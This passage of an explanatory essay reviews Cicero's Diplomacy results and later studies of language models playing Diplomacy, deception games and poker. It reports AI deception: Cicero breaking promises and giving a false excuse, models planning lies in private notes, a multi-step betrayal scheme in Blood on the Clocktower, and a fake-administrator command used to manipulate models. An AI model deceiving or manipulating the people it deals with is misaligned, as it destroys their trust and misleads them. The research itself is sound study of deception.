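From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which let them finish a game within two hours. Cicero faced 82 different people and averaged 25.8 per cent of the score. The other six players in each game split the rest, averaging 12.4 per cent each.

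Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played five or more, it came second to a player who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. It was tenth of all 83 participants in the full list of scores that Brown and colleagues published, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so luck may explain their scores.

As part of the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Each participant could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. This favoured those who played often, and only six participants played at least five games.

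These results support the claim that Cicero played at a human level in a fast online league, but they don't show that it would do as well in games where people have hours or days to negotiate. Bakhtin and colleagues expect such games to be harder because players discuss their plans in more detail.

Although the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, the researchers didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they were facing a program until the experiment was over. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that people who knew about it would try to identify it and treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to find the program so they could attack it.

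No player wrote during a game that they suspected Cicero was a program, and only one raised the possibility afterwards. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled that Cicero sometimes denied saying things that were still visible in the chat. He said players assumed their opponent was tired, drunk or mischievous because they weren't looking for a program. Time pressure probably also helped Cicero go undetected.

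To see how talk changed Cicero's orders, the researchers also compared the orders it gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn. They counted the times one player supported another's move and that move took place. Cicero was involved in 2.6 of these per game, compared with 2.1 under its start-of-turn orders and 3.5 for the human players. The conversations therefore made it better at coordinating, though still not as good as people.

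None of this shows how much of Cicero's score came from its messages and how much from its moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which describes later games between Cicero and people, notes that the original work left this unclear.

### What Cicero did not plan for

Cicero planned its messages around only their effect on the current turn's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it did not model how messages might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. The intents did cover a few later moves, but these were predicted from what people usually do rather than chosen by the planner.

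Suppose Cicero is considering an attack on Italy. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input but no messages, so it gives the resulting position the same value whether Cicero had promised Italy peace or had never written to it. A person would expect Italy to hold more of a grudge after a broken promise. Cicero could take Italy's angry messages into account once they arrived, but it did not anticipate them when evaluating the attack.

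Meta AI's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), describes Cicero as able to deduce that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and to "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero did write messages about long-term alliances, as people do, but the research paper describes no part of the system that planned how to earn someone's trust for later use.

Intents specified only moves, so the planner could not choose to have Cicero ask a question, explain its reasons or reveal a secret at a useful moment. The dialogue model sometimes did these things because it imitated human players. The researchers considered intents that would also set a message's tone or refer to third parties, but these would have been harder to infer from human messages and for the planner to choose. They might also have required kinds of message that the dialogue model had rarely seen.

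## Whether Cicero won by talking, and whether it lied

Cicero's league results could have come mostly from its moves rather than its messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes two sets of games that help separate the effects of moves and messages, one among copies of Cicero and one with people.

### Talk among copies of Cicero

In each of 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. In 60 games, the three wrote ordinary English. In another 60, their messages got through only if a program could translate them into statements about game actions. In the last 60, every message was picked at random from old human games, matched only by year and the two countries involved.

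The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the number of supply centres a player held at the end. Playing France instead of Russia, which was the median country, added 2.8 centres (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best message condition, which let through only statements about actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9), so meaningful messages did not do detectably better than random ones.

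A useful effect is still possible. Seven players share 34 centres, slightly under five each, so a gain of 0.9 would be almost a fifth of an average player's total. The recipients were also copies of Cicero, which were harder to persuade than people.

### Twenty wins in 24 games

In each game with people, two to four humans played and Cicero took the remaining seats. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them they would face a program. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

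Cicero won 20 of 24 games, which is a strong result but less lopsided than it sounds, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally strong, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more in about one in a hundred such experiments. Copies of Cicero won 20 per cent of the time on average and people at most 6 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for an average player.

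Whichever country they played, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did, by margins from 0.2 as Italy to 6.9 as Austria. Some of these averages rest on very few games. People played England only five times, for example.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* treats the wins as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. They suggest that Cicero's moves were better than its opponents', but 24 short games against a mixed group that included some top players cannot show that it beats the best. Each game also had three to five copies of Cicero, which may have predicted one another's moves better than they predicted people's. Telling players about Cicero could have helped it, or hurt it by leading them to unite against it or find it harder to work with.

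### Measuring persuasion and broken promises

To measure the effect of talk, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and they logged Cicero's plans. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. England has persuaded Germany if Germany's final orders include the move to Sweden. In symbols, a suggested action $a$ counts as successful persuasion when

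$$a\notin A_{\text{initial}}\quad\text{and}\quad a\in A_{\text{final}}$$

where $A_{\text{initial}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the recipient's orders before and after the talks. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment, whatever its reason.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
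| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.57% |

The detectors made mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. The persuasion detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. For broken commitments, the researchers checked 4,792 messages by hand. The detector had flagged 39 of them, of which 20 were real, and had missed eight real cases, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71.

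Those false alarms amount to about 0.4 per cent of the messages that contained no broken commitment, which is more than half of Cicero's rate of 0.76 per cent. If the detector made this mistake equally often for people and for Cicero, the real difference between them is proportionally larger than it appears in the table. But people may write in ways that confuse the detector more. In one case, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, and the detector mistook this for a promise to move to Serbia.

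Cicero's low rate of broken commitments also depends on counting by message. Each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments a game and each person about 1.4, but Cicero sent about 205 messages a game, compared with 107 for each person. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* noted a similar ratio of messages in the league and called Cicero's ease at handling six conversations at once an unfair advantage.

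Cicero and people both attempted persuasion in around 8 per cent of their messages, but people's attempts on other people succeeded twice as often as Cicero's. Cicero may have been less convincing, or its recipients may have discounted messages from a player they took for a program. The study did not separate these explanations. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows what moves to make, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

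### Suspicion and actual lies

People thought Cicero lied far more than it seems to have. They marked 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. In a survey after the games, 45 per cent of respondents agreed that human players had communicated transparently, but only 17 per cent agreed that the AI players had.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Senders also marked their own lies, and by that count people told each other 45. Recipients suspected 162 human messages and were right about five. Marking 162 at random would have caught about three lies. Cicero also sometimes contradicted itself, and recipients may have mistaken those errors for lies.

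Players admitted lying to Cicero in 273 messages, which is 5.3 per cent of those they sent it, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people. Players who thought an opponent was a program were evidently more willing to lie to it, and the researchers suggest that these players did not expect Cicero to hold grudges.

It is less clear how well players could tell who was a program. The average F-score of their guesses, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. But if three of the seven players were people, any of them could score 0.80 by labelling all six opponents as programs, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.

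The detector for broken commitments also covers only promises about moves. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the 842 messages that players had marked as lies in 12 earlier games among people. Only 286 concerned moves. In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information. In one of the games with Cicero, a person playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, without meaning it, and the detector had no move to check.

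Wongkamjan and colleagues also used Cicero's value function to look for offers that are too good to be true. For each proposal, they calculated how much the recipient would gain if the proposer kept the promise and lose if the proposer broke it, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient complied. A classifier combined these three numbers with the text of the message. In a test, 95 per cent of the messages it flagged were lies. Cicero itself never made these calculations, although it had the value function they require.

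### Two accounts of Cicero's honesty

Vice reported in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero's designers had made it totally honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* and cited it as an example of learned deception by an AI system.

Bakhtin and colleagues claimed only that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful". In December 2022, members of Meta's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might later depart from what it had discussed with a player but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a co-author of the Cicero paper, added that the team could see that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them and that the plan changed later.

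Much of the disagreement over whether Cicero lied comes from different definitions of lying. Lying ordinarily means saying something you know to be false in order to mislead. By that definition, a promise that matched Cicero's plan when it was sent was not a lie, even if Cicero broke it a minute later. Meta's defence depends on this definition, and checking that defence requires a record of the plan behind each message.

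*More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts a player's unannounced change of plan as deceptive, because the other player is still relying on the original promise. Checking this requires only the messages and the final orders. By this standard, Cicero did deceive people, and people deceived each other.

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. But a few broken promises are not enough, because the false beliefs must form a regular pattern that serves some outcome, such as winning.

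The definitions of lying give very different results even for human players. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, the senders had marked 75 as lies and experts judged 16 to be lies, but only three messages were in both groups. In one game, a person playing France promised to stay out of Burgundy, marked the promise as true and then moved there, which Meta would call a change of mind rather than a lie.

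### What the transcripts show

The main example in *AI Deception* comes from a league game in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany first agreed on a joint move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England against any attack there. When England believed the promise, Cicero let Germany know that their attack could begin. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it planned the attack with Germany before it made the promise to England.

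*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, points out that Meta's account is still technically possible, because Cicero recalculated its plan with every message and could have switched to helping England and then back. The essay calls this reading absurd and argues that the effect on England matters more than what happened inside the program.

The order of the messages counts against Meta's explanation but doesn't settle the matter. If Cicero planned to help Germany when it wrote to England, the message contradicted its plan and the filter should have blocked it, though in testing the filter missed about a third of such contradictions. If Cicero planned to help England at that moment, its plan changed twice. Park and colleagues argue from the messages rather than the plans behind them, and Goff was speaking about Cicero in general, not this game.

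Cicero could also gain from breaking a promise it had originally planned to keep. It predicted each player's orders partly from their conversations and then chose the best reply. Suppose it promises to support England and plans to do so, but the promise lowers the predicted chance that England will defend the North Sea from 70 to 20 per cent. An attack that was too risky before the promise may now be the best option. Cicero gave only a small bonus to orders that fitted its messages, so it could then switch to the attack without any part of the program having planned to deceive England.

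The other examples are easier to explain as changes of plan. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This may not have been the real reason, since the planner did not choose the dialogue model's explanations.

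One of Cicero's statements was plainly false. After it went offline for ten minutes during a game, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more. The dialogue model was imitating the kind of thing people write, and the planner didn't choose this excuse either.

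Calling Cicero an "expert liar" overstates this evidence. Park and colleagues chose a few examples from 40 games in which Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and did not estimate how often it broke its word. The later games suggest that Cicero broke its word about as often per game as people did and was less persuasive. Park and colleagues also say that Cicero beats human experts, which Bakhtin and colleagues did not claim.

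Self-play taught Cicero when attacking is to its advantage, but its training never rewarded a message for fooling anyone, so it is also only partly right to say that Cicero learned deception. Pluribus's training, by contrast, did reward successful bluffs. Because training never adjusted Cicero's mixture of honesty and deception to win more games, its many wins don't show that the mixture was close to the best possible, although *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that they do.

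But the honesty that Meta claimed is of limited use to an ally, because a message usually matches what Cicero plans when it sends it, but Cicero may change its plan before the turn ends. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who back out of sharing a flat. One had already signed for another property while pretending to be interested. The other meant to share but was later offered a job in another town. Only the first is a liar, but we would still expect the second to tell the prospective flatmate promptly. Bakhtin and colleagues describe nothing in Cicero that would make it warn an ally of a change of plan.

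The league's anonymity also reduced the consequences of breaking promises. MetaAI_Official explained that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. But league players could not see each other's usernames during games, so a player whom Cicero had betrayed would not recognise it in the next game.

### How much of Cicero was built by hand

Three days after Meta announced Cicero, Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published an assessment that Communications of the ACM later carried. They called the results "genuinely impressive", though not near world-champion level, and doubted that much of the system would be useful elsewhere. Experts had divided Cicero into specialised modules before training began and had made much of the training data specifically for it, including thousands of ratings of its messages,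 a collection of invalid messages and examples to stop it from miscounting units.

Marcus and Davis compared Cicero with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess entirely by self-play. AlphaZero could learn Go on a larger board with very little new human work. They guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch, on another 125,000 games played by people, if Diplomacy's map were changed to the Europe of 1400 or forces could travel by air. They expected little of Cicero's design to carry over to bidding in bridge, negotiating a team's work schedule or planning a wedding.

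The critics were right about Cicero as a finished system. Its planner needs Diplomacy's list of legal orders, and its dialogue model can only express plans made of those orders. The games among copies of Cicero strengthen the criticism, because the developers built intents and filters to improve the messages, and nobody has shown that better messages won Cicero more games.

Cicero's methods have transferred to other settings better than Cicero itself has. Some of its developers also applied human-regularised search to Hanabi, and a similar penalty for departing from human behaviour let simulated cars learn from half an hour of human driving. The estimate of 125,000 new games may therefore be far too high for learning the moves, but these examples do not show how much human conversation a new dialogue model would need.

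Some of Cicero's hand-built parts, such as the filters for nonsense, made up for its weak language model, which was small even for 2022. A better language model would need fewer of these parts, but it would not replace the list of legal orders or the simulator that computes their results. Cicero's developers could take both from the rules of Diplomacy.

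## General language models at Diplomacy, poker and games of lying

Cicero's developers built a planner, filters and a collection of rated messages for a single game. A general language model has nothing like these. Its developers train it for many sorts of work, and a researcher can have it play a game by describing the position in text and asking for a move. If it plays well, this is more direct evidence of general strategic skill than Cicero's results were. The evidence is still imperfect, because the text that language models learn from includes poker books and discussions of strategy.

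Most of these tests have language models play each other. The results can rank the models, but one of them will come first even if they all play badly, so a win is weak evidence of skill unless we know how strong the opponents were.

### Diplomacy without training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe a harness, a program that presents a game to a language model as text and carries out its replies. It lets models play full-press Diplomacy without any training on the game. The text for each turn includes:

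- the position of every unit and the owner of every supply centre
- for each of the model's units, the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemies and the nearest centres to capture, with a route to each
- every legal move
- the orders that all players gave in earlier turns, and the results
- the model's goals, its private diary and its relationship with each other player, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally

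For example, the entry for an Italian army in Venice lists Trieste as a neighbour that Austria controls and where an Austrian fleet could contest a move. The models exchange private or public messages, then write their orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again. If that fails too, the unit stays where it is.

Duffy and colleagues score each game with the formula

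$$\text{score}=Y_{\text{alive}}+SC+W\,(Y_{\max}-Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which the player dropped out, or the last year of play for a survivor, and $SC$ is the number of supply centres the player held then. $W$ is 1 for a player who won, in the year $Y_{\text{win}}$, and 0 for everyone else. Games could last until 1925, and the published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A player who survived with six centres would then score 31, and one who won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival alone is worth 25 points, whereas in Cicero's league a survivor with few centres scored almost nothing.

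Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model that could run on a home computer. OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2 points, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. The lowest score in the published ranking was 29.4, for Google's Gemma 3 12B, about four points more than a model would get for survival alone. An equal split of the board would give each player slightly under five centres.

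These scores show that the better models could outplay a weak one, but no people played, so the scores do not measure how any of the models would do against people. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results no longer measure the best models.

The models gave invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time, even when they were shown every legal move. Cicero's planner could not make this mistake because it chose only from legal orders.

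Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages. Without them, o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with only 0.65 when messages were allowed. The margins of error are around three points, so the difference could easily be chance. It is also possible, as the researchers suggest, that o3 was less likely to take its allies' territory in the games with messages because the other players had stayed on good terms with it even as it grew.

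### From three wins in ten to nine

The models also played too passively. With the original instructions, 58.9 per cent of the orders given by Mistral-Small, another small model, were holds, which keep a unit where it is. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and the share of holds fell to 24.1 per cent with the last, which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY".

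Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. If the prompts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 50 such experiments.

A low score in a test like this may therefore reflect poor instructions as much as poor ability. But the idea of attacking more came from people who had watched the models play. Attacking more may also have worked mainly because the opponents were passive. A human player who saw France attacking everywhere could organise an alliance against it.

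The researchers also used replays to improve their prompts. They replayed a single turn between 30 and 120 times with different prompts and compared the orders. Repeating the list of possible moves helped, as did adding 12 worked examples and leaving out the history of earlier orders. Replaying one turn used about an eightieth as much text as playing whole games the same number of times. A negotiator can't replay a negotiation to find out whether a bolder opening would have worked better.

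### How people and models negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared models' messages with people's, which is not possible using only games between models. They used about 4,000 human games from the website that supplied Cicero's training data and looked for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, expressing personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance.

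A language model labelled the messages. Three of the researchers checked its labelling by labelling 128 messages themselves. The model's labels agreed moderately well with theirs, and better than paid crowd workers' labels had.

All eight tactics correlated positively with gains in supply centres over the same year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20), and lowest for expressing personal thoughts (0.13). Even the highest correlation is weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

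This does not show that messages helped players win centres. Keen players probably write more and plan their moves more carefully, and a player whose attack is going well has more to discuss. When researchers varied only the messages among copies of Cicero, they detected no benefit from meaningful ones.

Li and colleagues then had three small language models write replies at 1,000 points in the human games. The models differed from people most consistently in how they used reassurance and personal thoughts. The model whose style was least human had been trained with a focus on reasoning in mathematics and code. Further training on 18,420 messages from human players who later gained supply centres made the models write more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

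The study measured how closely the retrained models resembled people, not whether they would win more games. Cicero's dialogue model had also learned from human messages, but it did not become as persuasive as people. The largest of the three models had 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues used a language model to find promises in the Diplomacy messages and check them against the next set of orders. They did this for four models, with eight games each.

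| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving a region alone, but support requires one exact order that matches the ally's move. The models' support orders were often invalid, and a model that tried to help but wrote the wrong order would count as having broken its promise.

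The checking was also imperfect. When the researchers ran the checking model three times on 50 messages, with different settings, the answers agreed 84 per cent of the time.

### Lies planned in private

Separating a lie from a mistake requires a record of the player's plan, as Meta's defence of Cicero did. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, obtained one by asking models to write down their plans. Groups of five models played six simple games, with ten rounds in each match. Every round had three stages:

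1. Each model privately wrote what it intended to do and what it would announce.
2. The models took turns to announce their moves to the group. The announcements were not binding.
3. Each model saw all the announcements and chose its move.

Shi and colleagues count it as a premeditated lie when a model writes a plan to order an expensive meal, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one. If the model's plan and announcement both mention the cheap meal but it then orders the expensive one, they count the change as impulsive.

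How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. These are the lowest and highest rates for each model when it played with copies of itself:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

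In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so misleading the others usually hurts the liar too. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, and each player would prefer that someone else make it.

Where the models broke their word most often, they had already written the deviation into their private plans in more than 90 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its deviations. It seems to have reacted to what the others announced.

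Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generates the written plan, which may not reflect the process that produces its choice. The procedure may also encourage lying, because the model must state its intended move and its planned announcement separately, which hints that they could differ. Shi's earlier experiments had no such planning stage. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) reports that in single-round games with assigned announcements, most of the time when a model broke a promise, its reasoning showed no sign that it was deceiving anyone.

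### Willing to deceive, or good at it

The Diner's Dilemma shows why a count of lies does not measure skill at lying. Five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal and let the others pay for most of it. In equilibrium, all five order expensive meals and each gets a payoff of 2, though each would get 3 if all five ordered cheap ones.

GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word almost equally often in this game, at 96.7 and 98.4 per cent. The copies of GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and each averaged 2.00. The copies of Llama announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99.

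GPT-5.2's lies therefore gained it nothing. Its copies rated one another's trustworthiness between 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they evidently did not believe the announcements. Llama did well because its copies ordered cheap meals, and its false announcements did not obviously help. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, then only 6 per cent of the time in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds.

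Lying did help when different models played together. Some models treated announcements as commitments, others treated them as empty talk, and the trusting models received lower payoffs. Shi and colleagues found differences of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting the outnumbered model speak last, after hearing everyone else, did not narrow the difference.

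A gain of this kind may come more from the victim's weakness than from the liar's skill. Duffy and colleagues found a clear example in Diplomacy, using a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in one round of talks. Mistral-Small played all the other countries. Lies improved a country's attitude 11 per cent of the time, and appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did worse. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege" worked 31 per cent of the time, though few people would fall for it.

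Counting false statements also misses some deception. Shi's thesis describes a third experiment, in which models gathered resources and could talk freely. Their planned deception consisted of withholding information, such as not mentioning something they had found, which a program that checks each message for lies cannot detect.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Some games require players to lie, so they test skill at lying rather than willingness to lie. In Blood on the Clocktower, a small evil team hides among a larger good team. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Every player has a character with a special power. Each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills someone. Each day all the players discuss what they know and vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing off the good players first.

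The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on having language models play this game. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 430 Elo points behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The usual formula turns this into an expected win rate for Astra of

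$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-430/400}}\approx 0.92$$

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5 and won with the following scheme:

1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives a clue about which players are evil.
2. One of the Demon's teammates was the Baron, whose power keeps working after death. The Baron privately pointed out that it was expendable and suggested that the Demon accuse it.
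3. The Demon accused the Baron, and the good players executed it.
4. The Undertaker, a good character who learns the identity of anyone the players execute, told everyone that the dead player really had been the Baron.
5. The good players took this as proof that the Demon was an honest Investigator. It became the most trusted player at the table and survived until the evil team won.

The scheme worked because the Undertaker's evidence was true and the good players assumed that nobody on the evil team would give up a teammate. It also had to be set up well before it brought any benefit. Cicero's planner could not have devised such a scheme, because the planner judged messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders.

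Patel chose this game because it was impressive, so it does not show how often models manage anything similar. Patel also writes that the games reveal the limits of current models in long-term strategy and reasoning. The rating combines the abilities to deceive others and to detect deception, so Astra could have earned much of its lead on the good team by catching Opus 4.6's lies.

All the players were language models. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added a similar game, Werewolf, to their Game Arena in February 2026, and all the players there are language models too. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking and could spot contradictions between a player's claims and votes. Neither test shows whether a model could fool experienced human players, who might notice different things.

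### Poker against a specialised program

Poker tournaments among language models have the same limitation. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest between nine chatbots, and that most of the models struggled with bluffing and basic maths. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played one another for 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. Game Arena also held a two-player poker tournament in February 2026, but the professional players it invited commentated and did not play.

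Poker has a more demanding test, because specialised programs already play it close to equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) lets any model play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned by self-play and also searches during the hand. No player can do much better than break even on average against such a program in a two-player game, so a model's average loss shows how far its play falls short.

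Provost and colleagues call GTO Wizard AI superhuman. Their main evidence is its win over another program, Slumbot, rather than a match against people. Slumbot won the last annual computer poker championship, held in 2018.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer language models against the same opponent, both alone and with a set of expert rules of the same name. The models played about 5,000 hands each, with AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used for Pluribus.

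| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −57 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −80 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill | −87 | 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | −132 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | 28 |
| Slumbot | −194 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 |
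| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 45 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −646 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 256 |

With a big blind of $100, GPT-5.5 would lose $13.20 a hand on its own. GPT-4 would lose about $136, more than twice as much as a program that never plays a hand if it can avoid it. The models' losses have thus fallen by about 90% in about three years. The tests took place in spring 2026 or earlier, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

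It is harder to judge how far the models are from human professionals, because none played in these tests. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That rate is against ordinary opponents, so it does not show how much professionals would lose to GTO Wizard AI.

### Why the models lose

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2 per cent of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Li, Wang and Huang cite a worse case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as a king and a queen with "no pair".

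Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's actions do not follow from its own reasoning. The models also relied on rules of thumb and misunderstood facts about the game.

Language models have a deeper weakness in bluffing. Pluribus planned for every hand it could hold, so its bets revealed little about its cards. Provost and colleagues found that language models instead seem to look for the best action with the cards they have. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise before any shared cards appeared, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did.

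The benchmark does not fully penalise this. In the earlier example of a $100 bet, bluffs earn nothing on average against an equilibrium opponent, so a player who never bluffed would do as well as one who bluffed correctly. The player who never bluffs earns less only when an opponent notices and starts to fold every time. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the models would probably lose more to a player who did.

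A model that bluffs readily can therefore still bluff badly. Good bluffing depends on how often a player bluffs across all the hands it might hold, and a model that considers one hand at a time can't track this.

### What expert rules add

PokerSkill is meant to help language models act on what they know about poker. At each decision, an ordinary program identifies the strength of the hand, the kind of shared cards on the table and the pattern of betting so far. It then gives the model only the relevant advice from a set covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand.

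The program also limits how long the model can keep betting or calling with a given hand. Each hand starts with one budget for attack and another for defence, and every bet uses some of it up:

$$B_{\text{rem}}=B(h,c)-\sum_t w(a_t)$$

Here $B(h,c)$ is the starting budget for hand $h$ in context $c$, and $w(a_t)$ is the weight of each earlier bet, which increases with the bet's size relative to the pot. A medium-strength pair might have enough budget to call one or two bets but not three. The program uses the remaining budget to produce a short list of reasonable actions, and the language model picks one.

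On its own, GPT-5.5 lost 132 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and with PokerSkill it lost 57. PokerSkill's rules without a language model also lost 132, so the combination did better than either part. But the version without a model always took the first action on the list, and a better way of choosing might have narrowed the difference. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement with PokerSkill is only slightly larger than the combined margin of error of its two results, so it could be chance.

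The paper's title claims "expert-level" play. The main support for this is that GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. GPT-5.5 also met that standard without PokerSkill. GPT-5.5 and Slumbot never played each other, and Slumbot is a program from 2018 rather than a human expert.

Li, Wang and Huang describe their method as free of training and solvers because it neither retrains the model nor uses a poker-solving program during play. However, the people who wrote the rules had spent years studying what such programs recommend. PokerSkill gives the language model some of that knowledge, much as the Diplomacy prompts gave it people's advice to attack. Experts would have less knowledge of this quality to write down for a contest that nobody has solved.

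## Whether training on games improves skill elsewhere

A language model that plays a game well may have general strategic skill or skill only in that game. One way to find out is to train a model on a game and then test it on tasks it has never practised. If games build general skill, the model should improve on those tasks.

### From Diplomacy to customer support

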